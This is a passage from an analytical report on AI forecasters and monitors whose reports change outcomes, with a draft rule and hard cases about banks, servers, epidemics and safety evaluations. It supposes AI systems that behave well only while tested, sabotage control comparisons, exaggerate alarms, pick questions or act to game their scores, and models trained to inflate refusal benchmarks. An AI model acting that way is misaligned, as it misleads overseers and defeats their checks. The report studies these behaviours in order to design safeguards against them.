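*Spillover* between the groups is harder to notice. Suppose that reading about one bank's danger makes people nervous about its neighbours, so that runs at banks with hidden forecasts rise from 10% to 14%. The measured difference would then be four points instead of eight, and detecting it would take about 1,320 cases per group. In the heart-trace trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the same 39 doctors treated patients in both groups. Alerts may have made them more watchful with everyone, which would shrink the measured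 benefit, or drawn their attention away from patients without alerts, which would inflate it. Randomising whole hospitals or towns reduces spillover, but it usually takes more cases because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes.

Hold-out sets also leave some people without a warning. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two medical systems. One gives Scottish family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. Hiding some of those scores may be acceptable, because any harm is likely to be slow and small. The other warns hospital staff of sepsis and updates every 15 minutes. The researchers consider hiding its alerts a gross violation of research ethics, even with the patient's consent.

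Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that refusing to hide any scores can be unethical too, since a score trained on contaminated outcomes may mislead doctors about every later patient. That argument is strong for the Scottish system, but it would not persuade many people to hide a sepsis alert. For the server, hiding 36 alarms would cause about nine extra failures, which a firm might accept once but not every month. A gentler design, which researchers used for a risk score in Wales, introduces the reports at different places on randomly chosen dates, so that everyone eventually gets them.

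A capable reporter might also behave differently during a test. Fixing each report before the draw stops it from writing one kind of report for hidden cases and another for published ones. But the reporter could still behave well only until the trial ends, so the firm would do better to keep hiding a few reports indefinitely. The reporter could also sabotage the comparison. If the bank forecaster can see which forecasts the newspaper left out, and can also sell shares, it could push the risk at those banks up to 18% as well. The two groups would then match, and the forecaster would appear to have no influence.

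Even a clean result doesn't show what incentive the reporter had. If an honest forecaster and one whose owner had bet against the bank both published 10%, they would cause the same eight-point rise. The heart alerts and the radiotherapy model both changed which patients lived, so the size of an effect also can't show whether anyone wanted it.

### Testing the other two routes

Hiding reports tests little beyond the report route. To test the instrument route, the firm could compare the main log with a second log that the monitor can't reach. The second log stands in for the server's true failures, since nobody can hold those fixed to see whether the reading still changes. The firm could then remove the monitor's access to the main log in randomly chosen hours. If the two logs disagreed in 2% of those hours and in 7% of the others, something about the monitor's access would be corrupting the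 main log.

The second reading must not depend on the report either. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* notes that a clinician's judgment isn't independent if the clinician has already seen the AI's classification.

To test the action route, an auditor needs a record of what the monitor did. A log of its commands helps the auditor decide where to look but doesn't establish cause, because a monitor that tries to rescue failing servers will also have sent commands just before many outages. The firm can distinguish harmful commands from rescue attempts by passing every command through a gate that blocks a random few. If servers fail more often when the gate lets a command through than when it blocks one, the command is doing harm. The log and the experiment won't cover commands that reach the server by a path nobody thought to gate.

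## Drafting the rule and trying it on hard cases

Experimenters can measure how far a monitor moved the failure rate, but the rule's drafters have to decide how much movement counts as a breach. To make the rule usable, they also have to specify which quantity it protects and for how long, which routes of influence it forbids, the default, the exceptions, and what the operator must log, disclose or withhold.

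### Choosing the trigger and the default

No single trigger suits all three routes. For the instrument route, any effect can count as a breach. An effect trigger also works for the action route if the rule allows small effects, such as the load from a few test requests. A trigger based on control incentives or intention would permit the monitor that stress-tests servers every hour. For reports, an effect trigger would forbid the useful alarm, so the rule has to depend on why the reporter gave that answer. Training signals are the easiest evidence of this to inspect.

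Inaccuracy would be a poor trigger for the rule. The radiotherapy model that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe became better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors after it began to harm patients. They use the term "beneficial self-defeating" for a model that looks worse because it has helped patients, and a hospital that judged such a model by its accuracy might withdraw it. They find that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, so monitoring based on it could miss the harm done by the radiotherapy model and count against a model that helps patients. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that predictions can match outcomes perfectly on average while explaining none of the variation between cases.

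The default needs care too. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was correct because hospitals had always sent such patients straight to intensive care. But if doctors sent them home because of the rating, more of them would die. A forecaster looking for a fixed point would do little better, because it would have to report a middling risk that led to middling care and middling results. Doctors need to know both the risk with admission and the risk without it.

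### A draft clause

The draft below is this report's own illustration and comes from no law or standard. Its numerical limits are placeholders.

1. Before the reporter answers, the operator writes down the target quantity Y, the reading that will settle it, and a protected period. The period runs from the moment the reporter receives the question until the reading is final.
2. The reporter must not change the reading except by changing Y.
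3. During the protected period, the reporter must not do anything apart from reporting that moves the probability of Y by more than one percentage point from what it would be if the reporter did nothing.
4. The reporter states how likely Y is if nobody receives its report, and labels the figure that way. If the answer depends on what readers do, it adds a figure for each response open to them.
5. Nobody may train, pay or select the reporter for the effect of its reports on Y, and the reporter may not choose an answer for that effect.
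6. Readers may act on a report that complies with clauses 4 and 5. What they do as a result is not a breach.
7. The operator logs every question, answer, refusal and command, and gives the supervisor an estimate of how far the reports moved Y. It withholds any report that it expects to raise the log-odds of a listed harm by more than 1 compared with silence.

The draft rule allows the first server monitor to report a 30% risk of failure if the engineers go home and 5% if they move the traffic. The second monitor breaks clauses 4 and 5 because it reports "failure certain" to provoke a shutdown.

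*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that past data can sometimes reveal the effects of predictions, but only if somebody recorded the predictions, so Clause 7 requires a log. The estimate goes to the supervisor because publishing it could change Y again.

The table compares the draft rule with earlier approaches for the bank where f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p and silence has the same effect as a forecast of 0.

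| Approach | Report | Chance of a run | Accurate once read? | Section that derives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the public outcome | 0% or 100% | 10% or 90% | No, 10 points out | Rewarding accuracy |
| Penalty for avoidable error only | 50% | 50% | Yes | Scoring |
| Brier score plus a point if there is no run | 0% | 10% | No, 10 points too low | Scoring |
| Counterfactual oracle | 10% | 18% | No, 8 points too low | Unread reports |
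| Range from silence to the fixed point | 10% to 50% | 18% to 50% | Yes, but vague | Unread reports |
| Path-specific objective | 10% | 18% | No, 8 points too low | Control incentives |
| Self-consistent forecast with a guardrail | None, because the guardrail blocks 50% | 10% | Nothing to read | Training |
| Ban on intended runs only, with an honest forecaster | 50% | 50% | Yes | Intention |
| Forecast sealed until the week ends | 10% | 10% | Yes, but too late to use | Institutions |
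| Draft clause | 10%, labelled "if nobody reads this" | 18% | The label is true, but the real risk is 8 points higher | This section |

No rule could make the forecaster publish a single accurate figure in time and also keep the chance of a run near 10%, because 50% is the only figure that remains accurate once published. The draft rule gives up some accuracy to keep the risk low, and relies on readers to notice the label.

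### An epidemic warning meant to prove false

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that, unless people intervened or changed their behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unrecorded cases. CDC's *Questions and Answers* called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". According to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, the whole epidemic ended with 28,610 reported infections.

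The warning may have worked, or the model may have been wrong. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, credit the worst-case figures with helping to prompt a very large international response, though both worked for the CDC, which published the warning. They also report that the same model predicted 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by late January if urgent action followed, and that 8,500 to 24,000 occurred. That is good evidence for the model's forecast with action but doesn't test its forecast without action. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, compare a projection of about 23,000 Liberian cases by 31 October with the 6,525 reported. The CDC had published its warning only five weeks before that date, so part of the slowdown may have begun before the warning came out.

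*Price as Focal Point* (2026) finds the same ambiguity when a prediction market gives one outcome an 85% chance and the other happens. Ortmann warns in *Performative paternalism* (2025) that the ambiguity also gives the maker of any bad model an excuse.

The CDC's figure complies with clause 4, because the agency stated what it assumed. But the agency published the figure to reduce the number of cases, which clause 5 appears to forbid. Clause 5 should therefore apply only to the figure itself. A named person should decide whether to publish it, and may consider the effects of publication but can't change the figure.

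The amendment forbids the system from exaggerating a forecast even when doing so would help. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated a population that reduces its contacts in response to forecasts. When people responded to forecasts quickly enough, peak infections fell by about 12%, compared with 8% when they responded to current infections. Overestimates could lower the peak further, while underestimates raised it. An honest forecast may therefore lead to more infections than an exaggerated one.

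But the simulated population never learns to discount inflated forecasts, and a real one probably would. And *The nexus between disease surveillance, adaptive human behavior and epidemic containment* (2025) finds that an overly aggressive early response doesn't always produce the smallest epidemic. Ortmann also discusses an objection from Winsberg and Harvard, who argue that choosing worst cases to get people to act settles in advance how to weigh the benefits of restrictions against their harms, a decision that belongs to the public and its representatives.

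### A monitor that may also repair faults

A reboot that lowers a server's risk from 20% to 2% moves Y by 18 percentage points and breaks clause 3. An exception for listed repairs would fix this if it required the repair to leave the server safer than it would have been had the monitor never touched it. Without that condition, a monitor could damage a server and then get credit for repairing it.

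The exception creates a problem for clause 4, which asks for the risk to an untouched server. If the monitor reboots every server it worries about, nobody can check that figure unless the firm blocks some reboots at random, as described earlier. If it blocked one in twenty, the average risk where the monitor wants to reboot would rise from 2% to

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%,

or about nine extra failures in every thousand such hours.

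The firm will also want to reward good repairs. A single system rewarded for avoiding outages might overstate a risk to get permission for a reboot. Using one system to forecast and another to repair reduces that incentive, but the firm then has to run both, and the repair system may lack information that the forecasting system has.

### Silence that alarms readers

Suppose the newspaper prints a bank forecast every Friday, and depositors react to a missing forecast as they would to one of 30%. The chance of a run in a silent week is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 34%, rather than the 10% it would be if silence were harmless. Clause 7 compares publishing with silence, so publishing 50% now counts as raising the log-odds of a run by only about 0.7, instead of 2.2. The clause therefore permits a forecast it was meant to block.

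Ortmann asks whether an economist who expects a bank run should warn the public or keep quiet. Keeping quiet protects the bank only if depositors don't notice the silence or can't tell what it means. The newspaper could make it less informative by leaving out some forecasts at random. Suppose 5% of banks are in danger and the newspaper withholds all their forecasts. If it prints all the others, a blank identifies a bank in danger. If it also leaves out a random fifth of the others, the chance that a blank means danger is

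0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%.

Readers lose a fifth of the harmless forecasts, and a blank still signals four times the usual danger. (A rival newspaper's forecast could fill the gap too, as the section on unread reports explained.)

Publishing a conditional forecast instead of leaving a blank may not help. Ortmann imagines an economist who says, correctly, that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. If that forecast is broadcast often enough, customers may become so nervous that withdrawals by 5% would start a run.

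### A reporter that chooses its questions

A reporter can influence outcomes with honest answers if it decides which questions to answer. Suppose two identical banks both have f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. Publishing a forecast of 10% for the first raises its chance of a run to 18%, while the second, with no forecast, stays at 10%. A forecaster whose owner has bet against the first bank could choose to answer only the question about that bank. Clause 5 doesn't prevent this because it covers only the choice of an answer.

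A forecaster can also improve its score by choosing which questions to answer. A monitor that answers only about servers with a 2% risk has an expected Brier loss of about 0.02. If it also answered about the same number of servers with a 30% risk, its average loss would be about 0.115, though its forecasts would be just as good.

The operator should therefore fix the list of questions, or draw questions at random, before the reporter sees the evidence. The operator can also score a refusal as though the reporter had given a fixed figure, such as 20%. The reporter then can't expect to gain by refusing, provided the score counts only when nobody reads the answer. The operator would still decide whether to withhold an answer under clause 7.

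A fixed list may leave out a bank that is about to fail, so the reporter needs a way to raise unlisted dangers privately with the supervisor, who then has to decide whether to warn anyone. The supervisor would then have the power to choose which banks get forecasts, a power the amendment took from the reporter.

### An evaluator whose scores change what developers build

Suppose an evaluator publishes R, the rate at which an AI model refuses dangerous requests on the evaluator's test. Y is the model's refusal rate in everyday use. Both rates start at 70%. The developer then trains the next version on requests copied from the test, and the new model refuses 95% of dangerous requests on the test but only 72% in everyday use. Publishing R has led to a model that is only slightly safer and a test that now overstates its everyday refusal rate by 23 percentage points.

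Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Charles Goodhart recalls finding a seemingly stable relationship between the demand for money and interest rates while working at the Bank of England. The Bank used this work to argue for lifting controls on lending in 1971, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the measure of money that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank preferred as an indicator. In a joking footnote for a 1975 conference, he stated as a law that when a government relies on a statistical regularity to control something, the regularity collapses. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity can be real but depends on the institutions in place when people collected the data.

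Campbell's law, formulated by the psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, also covers damage to the activity being measured. The more a number matters to decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. In an American experiment in Texarkana, companies earned money according to how much pupils' test scores improved, and they taught the pupils the answers to particular test questions. The scores became less informative, and the pupils lost time they could have spent learning something else. An AI developer might similarly neglect dangers the test doesn't cover, so that Y falls while R rises.

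A measurement can influence what it measures even when nobody games it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down a navigation system's fastest route by following it. Some responses to a safety score are also welcome, since developers may repair real faults that it reveals.

The draft gives contradictory answers here. Clause 2 forbids the evaluator to change the reading, R, without changing Y. Publishing the score does this by leading the developer to change R alone, but clause 6 excuses whatever readers do. Clause 6 should therefore excuse only readers' changes to Y, and clause 2 should require the evaluator to guard against readers who change R alone. The evaluator could keep some questions secret and publish the gap between scores on the secret and public ones. If the secret questions represent everyday use well, the model in the example would show a gap of 23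 points.

Outsiders can't easily check secret questions, and developers learn less from them about what to fix. Every published result also reveals a little about the hidden test, so the evaluator has to keep writing new questions.

### A system asked to predict its own behaviour

Suppose the firm asks a repair agent whether it will restart a server tonight. Y is the agent's own act. Clause 3 forbids the restart because it changes Y, and the default is useless because an agent that does nothing never restarts anything.

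Rewarding accuracy makes this worse. Suppose the agent would restart the server on 30% of nights if it considered only what the server needed. Reporting 30% honestly has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. If it instead predicts no restart every night and never restarts the server, its loss is zero, even if the server fails.

Some agents can never predict themselves correctly. Boeken and colleagues describe a system that follows pattern A when the forecast names pattern B, and follows B otherwise. A security patrol that reads its own forecast and avoids the predicted route would behave similarly.

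One amendment defines Y as what a frozen copy of the agent would do with the same information, but without seeing the question or the forecast. The firm could run the copy many times in a simulation and count the restarts. This restores a default and removes the reward for acting out a prediction. But the real agent may act differently from the copy after somebody has asked about its plans, and the copy may behave differently if it can detect the simulation.

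Often the firm wants a promise rather than a forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise to do this by tomorrow" is an act in itself. If the firm asks whether the agent will delete the logs, it probably wants the agent to promise not to, and wants that answer to influence what the agent does. The operator should therefore state in advance whether it is asking for a forecast or a promise, and exempt promises from clauses 3 to 5. Promises do make the agent less flexible, since an agent that has promised not to restart a server may have to let it fail.
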